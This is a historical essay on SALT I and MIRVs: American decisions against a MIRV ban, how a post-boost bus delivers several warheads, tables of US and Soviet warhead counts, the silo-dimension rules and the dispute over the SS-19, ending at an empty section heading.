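None of this proves that Kissinger designed the offer to fail. Kieninger cites no document in which Kissinger or Nixon gives that as the purpose of the inspection clause. The clause also had a legitimate use, because the American offer covered deployment, which only inspectors could check. In June 1969 Nixon told his advisers to raise inspection and, if they gave it away, to "get something for it". That sounds like an opening demand he expected to trade, but he did not trade it when the talks reached MIRVs, which weakens this more charitable reading.

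The refusal to add a production ban is better evidence of Nixon's intentions than the demand for inspectors. The American offer already depended on the test ban for its security, because a Soviet Union that complied with the test ban would have had no proven MIRV to manufacture. A production ban would have been impossible to verify from outside, and the White House could have objected to it on that ground, but by adding one the United States would have given up little except the right to stockpile its own MIRVs.

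Some of the administration's own advisers thought it could verify a MIRV ban without inspectors. The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of outside advisers to the president chaired by McCloy, told Nixon on 30 May 1970 that American intelligence could safely monitor such a ban. The scientists who advised Kissinger, including the physicists Richard Garwin, Wolfgang Panofsky and Sidney Drell, agreed. McCloy wrote to Nixon again on 27 June, complaining that the American offer exposed the government to the charge of being unreasonable and would almost guarantee another round of competition. He also doubted that Washington could negotiate a MIRV ban later if it separated the issue from the rest of the package.

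Pickering's State Department memo, *Meeting with the GAC*, mentions a letter to the president of 1 December, probably in 1970, in which the committee recommended another effort at an acceptable ban. In May 1971 McCloy warned Nixon that simple ceilings on ICBMs and SLBMs would leave both sides free to compete in MIRVs. The agreement Nixon signed a year later left them free to do so.

The advisers' confidence depended on stopping Soviet tests before they produced a usable weapon, and MIRV development for submarine missiles was harder to detect. The test ban also offered Moscow much less than it offered Washington. It would have assured the United States that the Soviet Union had no working MIRV, but the Soviet Union already knew that the United States had one. The only assurance useful to Moscow concerned American production and deployment.

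In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute in Washington, reaches a more moderate conclusion than Kieninger. He considers verification a factor but "hardly decisive", because the United States could have monitored a flight-test ban without inspectors. In his view, the United States acted mainly because Soviet forces were growing and it wanted to aim at Soviet military targets. He thinks hard-liners in both capitals considered MIRVs necessary and designed their offers to avoid a ban.

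Krepon's account fits the American documents better than either the claim that verification made a ban impossible or the claim that verification was only a pretext. Wheeler named targets when Nixon asked what MIRVs were for, and the Joint Chiefs ruled out a ban under any conditions. But some officials worried about cheating, and they had reason to worry about cheating on deployment. The evidence for deliberate avoidance is much stronger on the American side, where historians can compare the offer with what officials said in private.

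### Kissinger's explanations

In a 1983 Time essay, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger defended the decision to proceed with MIRVs. He wrote that Johnson had taken the decision and that the Nixon administration had made it irrevocable. None of the three reasons he gave for going ahead was verification.

Money was the most convincing motive for leaving warheads out. MIRVs were the only new strategic offensive programme that Congress was funding, at a time when the Vietnam War had made defence spending unpopular and the Soviet Union was rapidly building missiles. Laird gave much the same explanation in 1985, saying that MIRVs were cheap, would leave the United States with more warheads after a Soviet attack, and did not require an expensive increase in the number of missiles. The administration's 1972 briefing notes also describe MIRVs as the only offensive programme under way, so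 this motive was not invented afterwards.

Kissinger also wrote that the administration had doubted whether Soviet missiles could become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. Some officials may have believed this, but he had received contrary warnings. McNamara had told Johnson in January 1968 that accurate MIRVs on the SS-9 could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos, and Lynn quantified the danger in a memo of June 1969. Meanwhile, the administration was publicly citing the SS-9 as a reason to defend those silos with the Safeguard ABM programme.

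His remaining explanation was that the Soviet Union had ignored American hints about discussing a MIRV ban, but he did not say when or how the administration had given them. The American delegation in Helsinki had no authority to raise the subject, so Soviet silence there proves little. Smith thought Soviet negotiators might have been waiting for Congress to pressure the Americans into speaking first. Once the talks moved to Vienna, the Soviet delegation did make an offer on MIRVs, though a one-sided one.

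Kissinger's regrets began well before this essay. In a 1973 memo, *SALT MIRV Limitations*, he warned Nixon that unlimited Soviet deployment could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. That May he proposed to Brezhnev that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left the United States as the only country with MIRVed ICBMs. Brezhnev refused. In August Kissinger privately said the American position was so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it.

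After the Vladivostok summit of November 1974, Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Krepon considers this remark less than candid, since everyone involved had known that MIRVs would mean more warheads and more vulnerable silos. The 1969 memos support Krepon's account of what Kissinger had been told, but they do not show how seriously he took it. In June 1972 Kissinger was still assuring senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the five-year agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

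### Why launchers were the easier bargain

A limit on launchers was easier to verify than a limit on warheads, and it let the United States keep MIRVs, as it wanted. Freezing launchers also did not require Washington to cancel anything, because only the Soviet Union was still adding them. A limit on warheads would have constrained the United States first, because it was about to add warheads.

American officials understood this advantage. The 1972 briefing notes from Kissinger's office describe the agreements as "tailored to our strategic position and our force structure". Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant lead. *America's Cold Warrior* reports the historian John Maurer's interpretation that Nixon and Kissinger privately believed their approach to arms control favoured American advantages in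 the competition. On this view, leaving out MIRVs was part of their aim.

Maurer's interpretation explains why Nixon could want an agreement and also want to "hold the line" on MIRVs, but it works less well as an account of careful long-term strategy. Nixon told Kissinger a few weeks before the Moscow summit that he did not care about SALT, and by early 1973 Kissinger was trying to limit the Soviet MIRVs that the agreement had left unrestricted. Nitze, who was as competitive as either of them, thought they were giving up too much and wanted an agreement that would reduce the large Soviet missiles before the American lead in MIRVs disappeared.

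Moscow also needed a reason to accept a freeze that fell mainly on its own programmes. Smith had expected it to demand a halt to MIRV tests, but the Soviet Union obtained limits on ABMs instead. It had been seeking a separate ABM agreement since 1970. In spring 1971 Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, worked out a compromise through their private channel, and Nixon announced it on 20 May. The Soviet Union would get its ABM agreement in return for accepting some limits on offensive weapons at the same time. Neither side had to give up MIRVs, so the Soviet Union could still develop them, and it began testing them in the summer of 1973.

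### What is known about Soviet willingness

The American records show that Nixon wanted to keep MIRVs, that he did not let his negotiators explore a ban in Helsinki, and that advisers warned him about the consequences. These records are not enough to determine what the Soviet leadership would have accepted.

Some Americans thought Moscow wanted a MIRV ban. In July 1969 Smith heard that Soviet officials were saying the two countries could agree on a MIRV test ban quickly, while everything else would take much longer. But the reports came from junior officials, and he dismissed them as probably "irresponsible chit-chat". In late 1969 Nitze, who opposed a test moratorium, expected the Soviet side to propose a MIRV ban and a halt to flight tests, but its offer in April 1970 permitted the tests.

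The delegate in the WGBH interview said senior Soviet officials later told him they believed their government would have agreed to a ban on MIRV tests. The officials understood that a ban would have left the United States with a tested MIRV and the Soviet Union without one, but they thought the benefits would have justified the sacrifice. This is the most direct testimony that a ban was possible, but the delegate was recalling other people's opinions about a decision their government never made. He also acknowledged that freezing the American lead in testing would have been a real risk for Moscow.

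William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history of SALT I and thought it had harmed American security. But he did not believe that Nixon and Kissinger could have overcome the Pentagon's opposition to both a MIRV ban and a strict ABM limit, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree.

The chances of a MIRV ban were probably best before the United States had completed its tests. In early 1969, a moratorium would have left both countries without a fully proven MIRV. Kieninger thinks that by the summer of 1970, when the American tests were complete, Moscow could have accepted only a ban on testing, production and deployment together. The White House had refused to let its delegation find out whether the Soviet Union would accept those terms.

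## How a fixed number of launchers came to carry more warheads

Article IV of the Interim Agreement let both countries put new missiles into their existing launchers, and many of the new missiles carried several independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). The United States began converting launchers for these missiles in 1970 and had finished most of the conversions it planned before the Soviet Union had many MIRVs in service.

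### How one missile reaches several targets

A MIRVed missile flies like any other until its main stages burn out. On a single-warhead missile, the reentry vehicle then separates, and its speed and direction at that moment determine where it lands.

A MIRVed missile has an additional small stage, called a post-boost vehicle or "bus", that carries the guidance system, low-thrust engines and the reentry vehicles. The bus adjusts its velocity until it is on a path to the first target. It then releases one reentry vehicle, which continues along that path, and backs away. It fires its engines again to put itself on a path to the second target, releases another reentry vehicle, and repeats the process until none are left. A missile with MRVs does not adjust its path between releases.

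The adjustments can be small because the reentry vehicles still have thousands of kilometres to travel. On a flight of 10,000 kilometres, an extra metre per second along the line of flight moves the point of impact about six kilometres, while the same change sideways moves it only about one. One missile's targets must therefore lie within a limited area, longer than it is wide, known as its footprint. A first-person account on the defence website Warrior Maven describes the Minuteman III's footprint as "maybe three hundred miles across". Planners could aim its three warheads at three silos in the same region, but not at targets as far apart as Moscow and Vladivostok.

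The technique came partly from the space programme. In April 1960 an American rocket stage called Able-Star released several satellites from one platform. *MIRV* (Ruchonnet, 1976), a once-secret history written at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, describes this as a predecessor of the MIRV. Ruchonnet dates the idea of putting several warheads on one missile to the mid-1950s and the idea of aiming them separately to 1962.

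### What designers gave up

A missile's throw-weight includes the bus, its fuel and a heat shield for every reentry vehicle, as well as the warheads. Dividing it among more warheads makes each one smaller and usually lowers the combined yield. The Minuteman II carried one warhead of more than a megaton. The first Minuteman IIIs carried three of 170 kilotons each, or 510 kilotons in all, according to *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), a set of tables from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

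In 1967 Paul Nitze, then deputy defence secretary, gave Congress a more extreme comparison, according to CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs*. A missile carrying ten 50-kiloton warheads had a twentieth of the yield of a missile carrying one ten-megaton warhead, but it could destroy ten times as many airfields.

According to Ruchonnet, an influential group in the US Air Force wanted to keep large warheads and was reluctant to divide the Minuteman's payload. It preferred to use decoys to confuse Soviet defences. Other opponents of MIRVs would rather have built more missiles. The Minuteman had little throw-weight to divide, because its designers had sized it in the 1950s around the largest solid-fuel engines they thought practical, and the government never paid for a bigger missile and silo. Engineers modified the missile twice to increase its throw-weight. In January 1965 they studied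 fitting seven reentry vehicles of 68 kilograms each to the Minuteman II, but the Minuteman III carried three larger ones.

A missile can also trade range for payload, carrying extra reentry vehicles if its targets are closer or fewer if they are farther away. The number of warheads on a missile is therefore partly a choice that its owner can change later.

### The American multiplication

A country's total number of missile warheads is the number of launchers of each type, multiplied by the warheads on each missile of that type, and added up over all the types:

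total warheads = Σ (launchers of type *i* × warheads per missile of type *i*)

The Interim Agreement limited only launchers. In March 1973, less than a year after the signing, Kissinger told the National Security Council that the real threat came from accurate MIRVs rather than launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*.

The American ICBM force is the simplest example. In 1969 it had 1,054 launchers, each holding a missile with at most one warhead. The Air Force put its first Minuteman IIIs on alert at Minot, North Dakota, on 19 August 1970, and by 12 July 1975 it had 550 of them. The other silos held 450 Minuteman IIs and 54 Titan IIs with one warhead each:

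(550 × 3) + (450 × 1) + (54 × 1) = 2,154 warheads on 1,054 launchers

The number of warheads had doubled without any new silos. The exact total was 2,144, because ten of the Minuteman IIs carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, to send launch orders to American forces in wartime. Kissinger's office had projected nearly the same figures in its 1972 briefing notes, with about 1,100 Minuteman reentry vehicles before the programme and 2,100 after it.

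The increase at sea was larger but is harder to calculate, because it depends on how many warheads each missile carried. The submarine *James Madison* left on the first Poseidon patrol on 31 March 1971, carrying 16 missiles. By the end of 1978 the US Navy had equipped 31 submarines with Poseidon, for a total of 496 launch tubes.

| Warheads on each Poseidon | Basis for the figure | Warheads in 496 tubes |
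|---|---|---|
| 9 | Probable average in the 1970s, from Nitze's Senate testimony | 4,464 |
| 10 | Usual maximum, and the figure in most tables | 4,960 |
| 14 | Most that the Navy had flight-tested | 6,944 |

The difference between the lowest and highest totals is almost 2,500 warheads, more than the entire American ICBM force carried. American officials knew about this margin. According to the briefing notes, the United States could add 1,500 to 2,000 reentry vehicles to its submarines by accepting a shorter range. That would have raised the load on each of the 496 missiles from 10 to 13 or 14.

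The Navy's other 160 tubes still held the Polaris A-3 with its MRVs. If each of those missiles counts as one warhead and each Poseidon as ten, the 656 American tubes carried 5,120 warheads at the end of 1978, up from 656 in 1970.

In his 1973 memo on MIRV limits, Kissinger told Nixon that an immediate freeze would stop the programme at 350 of the 550 planned Minuteman IIIs and 416 of the 496 planned Poseidons. The 416 apparently included missiles for submarines still under conversion. At three warheads per Minuteman III and ten per Poseidon, a freeze would have prevented the United States from adding about 1,100 warheads.

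### The Soviet sequence

According to the Office of the Historian, CIA director James Schlesinger told the National Security Council in March 1973 that the Soviet Union could begin deploying MIRVs about two and a half years after it started testing them, but would probably take somewhat longer. The first Soviet MIRV tests took place a few months later.

Sources differ on when the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVed missiles. Kieninger gives 1974, while *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives 1975. The earlier edition of the Natural Resources Defense Council tables, Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1990), first lists them at the end of 1975. Some of the disagreement may arise because some authors count from the first missiles in silos and others from the first operational units. Whichever date is right, Soviet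 engineers were at least as fast as the CIA had thought possible.

Three new ICBMs carried the MIRVs. The SS-17 and SS-19 replaced the lighter SS-11, and the SS-18 replaced the heavy SS-9, all in existing silo fields.

| Missile | Warheads on MIRVed versions | First listed with MIRVs (year-end) | MIRVed launchers, end of 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-17 | 4 | 1975 | 150 |
| SS-18 | 8, later 10 | 1977 | 308 |
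| SS-19 | 6 | 1975 | 360 |

Each type also had single-warhead versions. Every SS-18 in service at the end of 1975 carried only one warhead, so knowing that the Soviet Union had deployed a new missile was not enough to tell how many warheads it had added.

By the end of 1985 the older single-warhead versions of these three missiles had gone. Another 580 Soviet ICBMs of other types each counted as one warhead:

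(308 × 10) + (360 × 6) + (150 × 4) + (580 × 1) = 6,420 warheads on 1,398 launchers

The same force had carried 1,587 warheads on 1,587 launchers at the end of 1974. The number of warheads quadrupled while the number of launchers fell by 12 per cent.

Soviet submarines followed more slowly. Norris and Cochran list the first Soviet MIRVed submarine missile, the SS-N-18, in 64 tubes at the end of 1977, but *The Origin of MIRV* dates its deployment to 1978. The SS-N-18 carried up to seven warheads. The SS-N-20, with up to ten, entered service on Typhoon submarines in 1981, and the SS-N-23, with up to four, followed in 1985.

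### The two forces from 1970 to 1989

The figures below come from the 1990 edition of Norris and Cochran, which ends with 1989. They are year-end totals and include launchers undergoing overhaul or conversion, but not test launchers or spare missiles. Bomber weapons have their own column because the agreement did not cover bombers.

| End of year | Country | Missile launchers | Missile warheads | Warheads per launcher | Bomber weapons | All strategic weapons |
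|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | United States | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1.1 | 3,339 | 5,239 |
| 1970 | Soviet Union | 1,678 | 1,648 | 1.0 | 568 | 2,216 |
| 1972 | United States | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2.4 | 3,845 | 7,873 |
| 1972 | Soviet Union | 2,050 | 2,005 | 1.0 | 568 | 2,573 |
| 1975 | United States | 1,710 | 6,112 | 3.6 | 3,978 | 10,090 |
| 1975 | Soviet Union | 2,358 | 2,649 | 1.1 | 568 | 3,217 |
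| 1980 | United States | 1,646 | 7,040 | 4.3 | 3,568 | 10,608 |
| 1980 | Soviet Union | 2,388 | 6,912 | 2.9 | 568 | 7,480 |
| 1985 | United States | 1,668 | 7,870 | 4.7 | 4,104 | 11,974 |
| 1985 | Soviet Union | 2,378 | 9,292 | 3.9 | 720 | 10,012 |
| 1989 | United States | 1,592 | 7,592 | 4.8 | 4,885 | 12,477 |
| 1989 | Soviet Union | 2,305 | 10,092 | 4.4 | 1,228 | 11,320 |

The launcher column adds ICBM and SLBM launchers together. Norris and Cochran's Soviet launcher totals for 1970, 1972 and 1975 do not equal the sum of their component figures. Their Soviet counts also include launchers on older submarines that the agreement exempted. Missiles on some of those submarines seem to be missing from the warhead totals, which would explain why the Soviet Union has slightly fewer warheads than launchers in 1970 and 1972. A missile with MRVs counts as one warhead.

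American missile warheads quadrupled between 1970 and 1989, while launchers fell by 7 per cent. The Soviet Union still had about one warhead per launcher in 1975. By 1989 it had nearly four times as many missile warheads on slightly fewer launchers, and most of that growth came after the agreement's five-year term ended in October 1977.

The Soviet warhead figures are less certain than the American ones. American intelligence did not know exactly how many warheads each MIRVed ICBM carried, so Norris and Cochran used either the most it could carry or the number set by later treaty rules, though they thought it unlikely that every missile was full. They also lowered their figure for the SS-N-18 from seven warheads in the 1990 edition to three in Norris and Cochran (1997). That change alone would reduce the Soviet missile total for 1985 by 896 warheads, but other revisions largely offset it.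 The later edition's overall Soviet total for 1985 is 9,997, almost the same as before.

Bombers are the main uncertainty on the American side. Kissinger's office said in 1972 that about 280 B-52s would be able to carry up to 20 short-range attack missiles each, or 5,600 if all were full. The United States had only 1,140 of these missiles in operation from 1975. The actual load depended on each bomber's role in the war plan, which was secret.

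The Pentagon's published totals, which Norris and Cochran reprint, are lower for both countries. They give 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972, and 9,000 and 7,000 in January 1981. Norris and Cochran attribute part of the gap to secrecy about bomber loads. In these figures too, the United States added warheads first and the Soviet Union caught up later. For 1990, the Naval Submarine League gives an American total of about 12,304, within 2 per cent of Norris and Cochran's figure for the end of 1989.

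### What officials expected in 1972 and 1973

Forecasts of the American force mostly described existing plans, and the plans changed little. The United States reached both totals in Kissinger's 1973 memo, 550 Minuteman IIIs in 1975 and 496 Poseidons in 1978. *Time* had expected a faster buildup, predicting around 1970 that the country could have more than 8,000 missile warheads by the mid-1970s, up from 2,700. It had about 6,100 at the end of 1975, partly because the Navy had not finished converting its submarines. *Time* had also assumed that a Poseidon could carry up to twelve warheads.

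Some warhead figures that circulated in 1972 are hard to reconcile. According to Kieninger, Alexander Haig, who was Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Ronald Reagan in June that the 1,710 American missiles allowed under the agreement carried about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. American missiles had only about 4,000 warheads even at the end of that year. Haig's American figure is close to the Pentagon's total for missiles and bombers together, so he was probably counting bombers too. Including bombers does not explain his Soviet figure, which was well above the Pentagon's 2,500.

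Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the agreement, and it did. At the end of 1977 the United States had about 7,000 missile warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,700. But the Soviet Union had already moved ahead in ICBM warheads, by 2,363 to 2,144. It overtook the United States in total missile warheads in 1981, or in 1982 if the SS-N-18 carried only three warheads. The United States kept its lead in missile and bomber warheads combined throughout the 1980s because of its bombers.

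Schlesinger gave the National Security Council two estimates of how far the Soviet buildup could go. If the Soviet Union combined its throw-weight with American technology, it could put 20 small reentry vehicles on each large missile and six on each smaller one, or about 12,000 in all. He thought it more likely that Soviet designers would choose fewer, larger warheads, with 12 on each large missile and three on each smaller one. That comes to about 7,000 warheads on the 313 heavy and 1,096 lighter ICBM launchers that Moorer listed that month. Schlesinger expected the Soviet Union to have a substantial number of MIRVs in about ten years.

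At the end of 1983 the Soviet Union had 6,270 ICBM warheads, so the case the CIA considered more likely was close on the total and the date. It was less accurate about how the warheads would be distributed among the missiles. The large SS-18 carried eight or ten warheads, the SS-17 and SS-19 carried four or six, and more than half of the lighter missiles had no MIRVs.

Some later intelligence projections had the Soviet Union reaching as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, more than twice the 6,420 it had at the end of 1985. Kieninger writes that the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, and Norris and Cochran's figures give a similar average of 480 for the ten years to the end of 1984.

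## The rules on replacing missiles and enlarging silos

The Interim Agreement placed two limits on the missiles that could go into existing silos. Article II barred both countries from converting launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones, and an agreed statement barred them from significantly enlarging silos during modernisation. American negotiators wanted these rules to keep missiles as big as the SS-9 out of the roughly 1,000 silos that held the much smaller SS-11, and the rules did so. But the Soviet Union replaced many of its SS-11s with the SS-19, which was about 50 percent larger and carried six warheads, while the SS-11 counted as one.

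### The undefined terms

On the day of the signing, Gerard Smith said that "significantly increased" meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 per cent in a silo's present dimensions. Vladimir Semenov replied that this was also the Soviet understanding. The published text of the *SALT I Interim Agreement* lists the exchange as a common understanding, so it applied to both sides.

The two delegations never agreed on what made a missile "heavy". The United States had wanted a numerical definition that would stop Soviet light missiles from growing, according to a Defense Department paper that the White House aide James Connor (1976) passed on in *SALT Compliance* after President Gerald Ford had read it. The Soviet delegation rejected every version. Smith's delegation then said in a statement of its own that the United States would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater"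 than that of the largest light ICBM in service. Nobody put a percentage on "significantly" for missiles, although the two men had just done so for silos. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed with the statement.

The largest light missile was the SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic metres. Sidney Graybeal, who had worked on the American delegation, said at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the United States had wanted to set the upper limit for light missiles at about 70 cubic metres.

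Article II did not restrict silos that already held heavy missiles, so the Soviet Union could replace an SS-9 with an SS-18, which was also heavy.

### Why the negotiators measured silos

Graybeal said the delegation turned to silo dimensions because it could not get a limit on missile volume. Silo dimensions could serve as a substitute because a missile cannot be longer or wider than its silo, and analysts could measure silos in satellite photographs.

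The percentage came from bargaining at the Moscow summit. According to the minutes of a March 1975 meeting of the National Security Council (1975), Henry Kissinger said that Leonid Brezhnev had at one point agreed to no increase. A Soviet official named Smirnov withdrew the offer the next day, and the two sides settled on 15 per cent. Kissinger added that they had never decided whether the 15 per cent applied in every direction or only one.

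The difference was considerable, because a cylinder's volume depends on its depth multiplied by the square of its diameter.

| Dimension enlarged | Growth in silo volume at 10 per cent | Growth in silo volume at 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 10 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Diameter only | 21 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Both | 33 per cent | 52 per cent |

American officials gave Congress the stricter interpretations. Paul Nitze testified in 1972 that the negotiating record allowed a 15 per cent increase in a silo's depth or diameter, but not both, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, told Senator Henry Jackson in writing that Soviet light missiles could grow by only about 30 per cent in volume, which is close to the volume gained by making a silo 15 per cent wider but no deeper.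 Neither interpretation appeared in anything the Soviet Union had accepted.

The monitoring seems to have worked. Perry wrote in 1977 that Soviet changes to silos had been fairly slight, and that Moscow had obviously assumed the United States would notice them. At the March 1975 meeting, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, told Ford that the silo for the SS-19 was "the same". His colleague Carl Duckett said some silos were 15 per cent deeper but narrower, which held down their volume.

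### How a larger missile fitted

Most missiles of the time ignited their engines inside the silo, a method called hot launch, which required space around the missile for the exhaust to escape. In a cold launch, pressurised gas pushes the missile out of the silo before the engines ignite, so a wider missile can fill much of that space. The defence analyst Colin Gray, quoted by the Heritage Foundation, estimated that cold launch could increase a silo's usable diameter by up to 50 per cent. A missile 50 per cent wider would have 2.25 times the volume at the same length.

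The Soviet Union used cold launch for the SS-17 and SS-18. Gray notes that the SS-19 used a conventional hot launch. Its designers fit a larger missile by leaving less of the silo empty. Kissinger called this "better utilization of the existing space" and told Ford that the United States could do the same with the MX, a large missile it was then developing. He said that American silos had even more unused space and that the MX would be in the same class as the SS-19 even if the silo were not enlarged.

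The SS-19 had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, 45 per cent more than the SS-11. Colby said its throw-weight was also much greater. American officials later set a throw-weight limit of 3,600 kilograms for a light missile of their own in the SS-19's class, which gives a rough idea of what the Soviet missile could deliver.

The number of warheads in a silo depends on four quantities:

warheads per silo = silo volume × (missile volume ÷ silo volume) × (throw-weight ÷ missile volume) × (warheads ÷ throw-weight)

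The 1972 rule limited only silo volume, so engineers could still increase the number of warheads per silo. Filling more of the silo allowed a larger missile. Better engines and lighter structures could let a missile of the same volume carry a heavier payload, and smaller warheads could let more of them fit within a given payload weight. In an SS-11 silo converted for the SS-19, the number of warheads rose sixfold while missile volume rose by less than half, so the number of warheads per unit of missile volume must have grown about fourfold.

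William Clements, the deputy defence secretary, made part of this argument at the March 1975 meeting when he said that technology was fitting more and more into small volumes, so volume would not be a good measure of capability in the long run. By the same reasoning, an agreed limit on missile volume would have stopped the SS-19 but not later improvements in smaller missiles. A limit on something visible restrains a hidden quantity only while the relationship between them stays roughly fixed. Here that relationship depended on missile design, which Article IV left both countries free to change.

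### The Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments took the dispute to the Standing Consultative Commission, which they had set up in December 1972 to handle compliance questions and work out procedures for carrying out the agreements. It first met in Geneva in May 1973 and held at least two sessions a year. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The proceedings were private, which Graybeal, the first American commissioner, thought made the exchanges more useful. Either side could raise an ambiguous activity without outsiders immediately concluding that it was a violation.

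The commission could not rule on complaints. It could only help the two governments reach an understanding, and it spent most of its time on procedures rather than accusations. In July 1974, for example, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed rules the commission had drafted for dismantling old launchers. A country had to finish dismantling a launcher within four months after the submarine replacing it began sea trials.

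In early 1976 the Soviet Union missed this deadline for 41 launchers. It admitted the delay before the Americans raised it and agreed to start no more sea trials of replacement submarines until it had caught up. Graybeal called this breach of the procedures the only clear Soviet violation he knew of. He did not believe the Soviet Union had exceeded its limit on working launchers.

The commission also dealt with doubts about what satellites could see. In 1973 American analysts noticed new Soviet silos that would have broken the freeze if they had been for missiles. Soviet officials said they were launch-control centres, and the United States accepted this after several years of study. The Soviet Union objected to the large shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos during construction. The United States said the shelters were only for protection from the weather, but it reduced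 their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

A 1977 complaint concerned the silo rule. Soviet crews had covered a test silo with a large net while converting it, and American officials argued that such covers could hide changes in a silo's dimensions. The Soviet side replied that the agreement did not apply to this activity, but later removed the net.

### The dispute over the SS-19

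The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, but the United States did not raise the matter in the commission until a special session in early 1975. Raymond McCrory, a CIA official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that analysts had needed time to determine the missile's volume precisely. Graybeal said officials had also disagreed about how to approach the problem.

At the special session, the Americans argued that the SS-19 was "significantly greater" in volume than the SS-11, using the phrase from their own statement. The Soviet side answered that the Interim Agreement limited launchers, not missiles, that the limit on silo dimensions was an adequate safeguard, and that the negotiators had settled the question in 1972. In April the two sides suspended the discussion because negotiators were already working on a definition for SALT II. Graybeal thought this sensible,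 since a country that negotiates one issue in two places is "likely to buy the same horse twice".

American officials had not expected to win on legal grounds. Kissinger (1975) wrote in a briefing paper for Ford, *Meeting of the National Security Council*, that the United States had "little legal basis" for claiming a violation. He explained that the United States raised the issue to show the importance it placed on controlling heavy missiles and to prepare for a more precise rule in the next agreement.

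Jackson was meanwhile holding hearings on Soviet compliance. According to the Office of the Historian, Kissinger thought Jackson wanted to use loopholes in the 1972 agreement against the outline of SALT II that Ford and Brezhnev had approved at Vladivostok. On 5 March James Schlesinger, by then defence secretary, told the National Security Council that unilateral statements "make you feel good, but not much else". He also pointed out that the United States would violate its own statement if it built a missile like the SS-19, while the Soviet Union, which had never accepted the statement, would not.

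Schlesinger testified the next day. When Jackson suggested that the Soviet changes were a clear violation, Schlesinger replied that they went against the US interpretation of its own declaration, but that he was "not sure what binding force that has on the Soviets". He was almost certainly referring to the statement on heavy missiles, because the hearing was about the 1972 agreements, although Perry, who quotes the exchange, says it concerned the Vladivostok understanding.

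The State Department also concluded, in reports of February 1978 and July 1979, that the SS-19's size did not violate the Interim Agreement. Both reports said that the Soviet delegation had made clear in 1972 that it disagreed with the American statement.

### Bad faith or lawful use

The Heritage Foundation agreed that the SS-19 had not broken the letter of the agreement but thought the legal question was too narrow. It argued that Moscow had deliberately left terms undefined to protect weapons it was developing or about to test. Graybeal's testimony supports this in part. He said the Soviet negotiators knew the size of the SS-19 and were not going to agree to a definition that would have prohibited it. Brezhnev also denied in several meetings that the Soviet Union was enlarging its silos. Kissinger recalled that Brezhnev had denied every method except the one Soviet engineers were using,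 digging deeper.

But Soviet negotiators had openly refused the definition. During the talks, a Soviet adviser had even told an American adviser that a larger missile was coming. Senator Charles Percy later described that missile as halfway in size between the SS-11 and the SS-9. Graybeal said "no one should have dreamed" that the silo rule solved the problem of the SS-19, and he did not think anyone working on it at the time had believed it did. He considered the "spirit of the agreement" an American invention that meant little to Soviet officials, who went by the text.

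The Soviet Union's actions are therefore better described as lawful use of a gap in the agreement. It had rejected the restriction before signing, so ignoring it afterwards was not bad faith, and Kissinger planned to use the same gap for the MX.

Jackson had better grounds for complaint against the Nixon administration. In an August 1975 letter to Kissinger, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Strategic Arms Limitation* file, he wrote that officials had assured Congress that the agreement would not allow significantly larger replacement missiles and that the administration would treat any such missile as a violation. Officials had presented their own interpretation to Congress as a safeguard, although they knew the Soviet Union had rejected it.

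At the March 1975 meeting, Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said he wanted to define heavy missiles by throw-weight. Kissinger replied that the Soviet Union would never accept this, but it later did in SALT II, which separated light from heavy missiles by launch-weight and throw-weight, with the SS-19 as the largest light missile. The two sides still did not agree on what the SS-19's launch-weight and throw-weight were. The United States announced that it would use a launch-weight of 90,000 kilograms and a throw-weight of 3,600 kilograms for its own new missile, and the Soviet Union said nothing. Senator John Glenn complained in 1979 that Washington was again relying on a unilateral statement, and Graybeal warned the senators not to mistake Soviet silence for agreement.

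## How much of the buildup the agreement caused

The Interim Agreement permitted almost all of the growth in missile warheads during the 1970s, but it probably caused little of it. The evidence suggests that the two countries would have deployed about as many warheads without the agreement, or more. A more serious criticism is that a different agreement, reached earlier, might have prevented most of the buildup.

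### Programmes older than the agreement

President Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in 1965. At the end of 1972, three months after the agreement took effect, the United States had about 4,000 missile warheads, up from 1,900 two years earlier. About two-fifths of the growth in the number of American missile warheads between 1970 and 1980 had happened by then.

The Soviet buildup may not have been a response to the agreement, even though the Soviet Union did not test a MIRV until 1973. American intelligence agencies had expected Soviet MIRVs since at least October 1968, according to an estimate printed in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces* (1968). They thought that once the Soviet Union had about as many ICBMs as the United States, it would pay more attention to improving them, with or without an arms agreement. The timing of the SS-19 supports this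 view. It first flew in April 1973, six months after the agreement took effect, and Soviet negotiators already knew its size in 1972.

### If there had been no agreement

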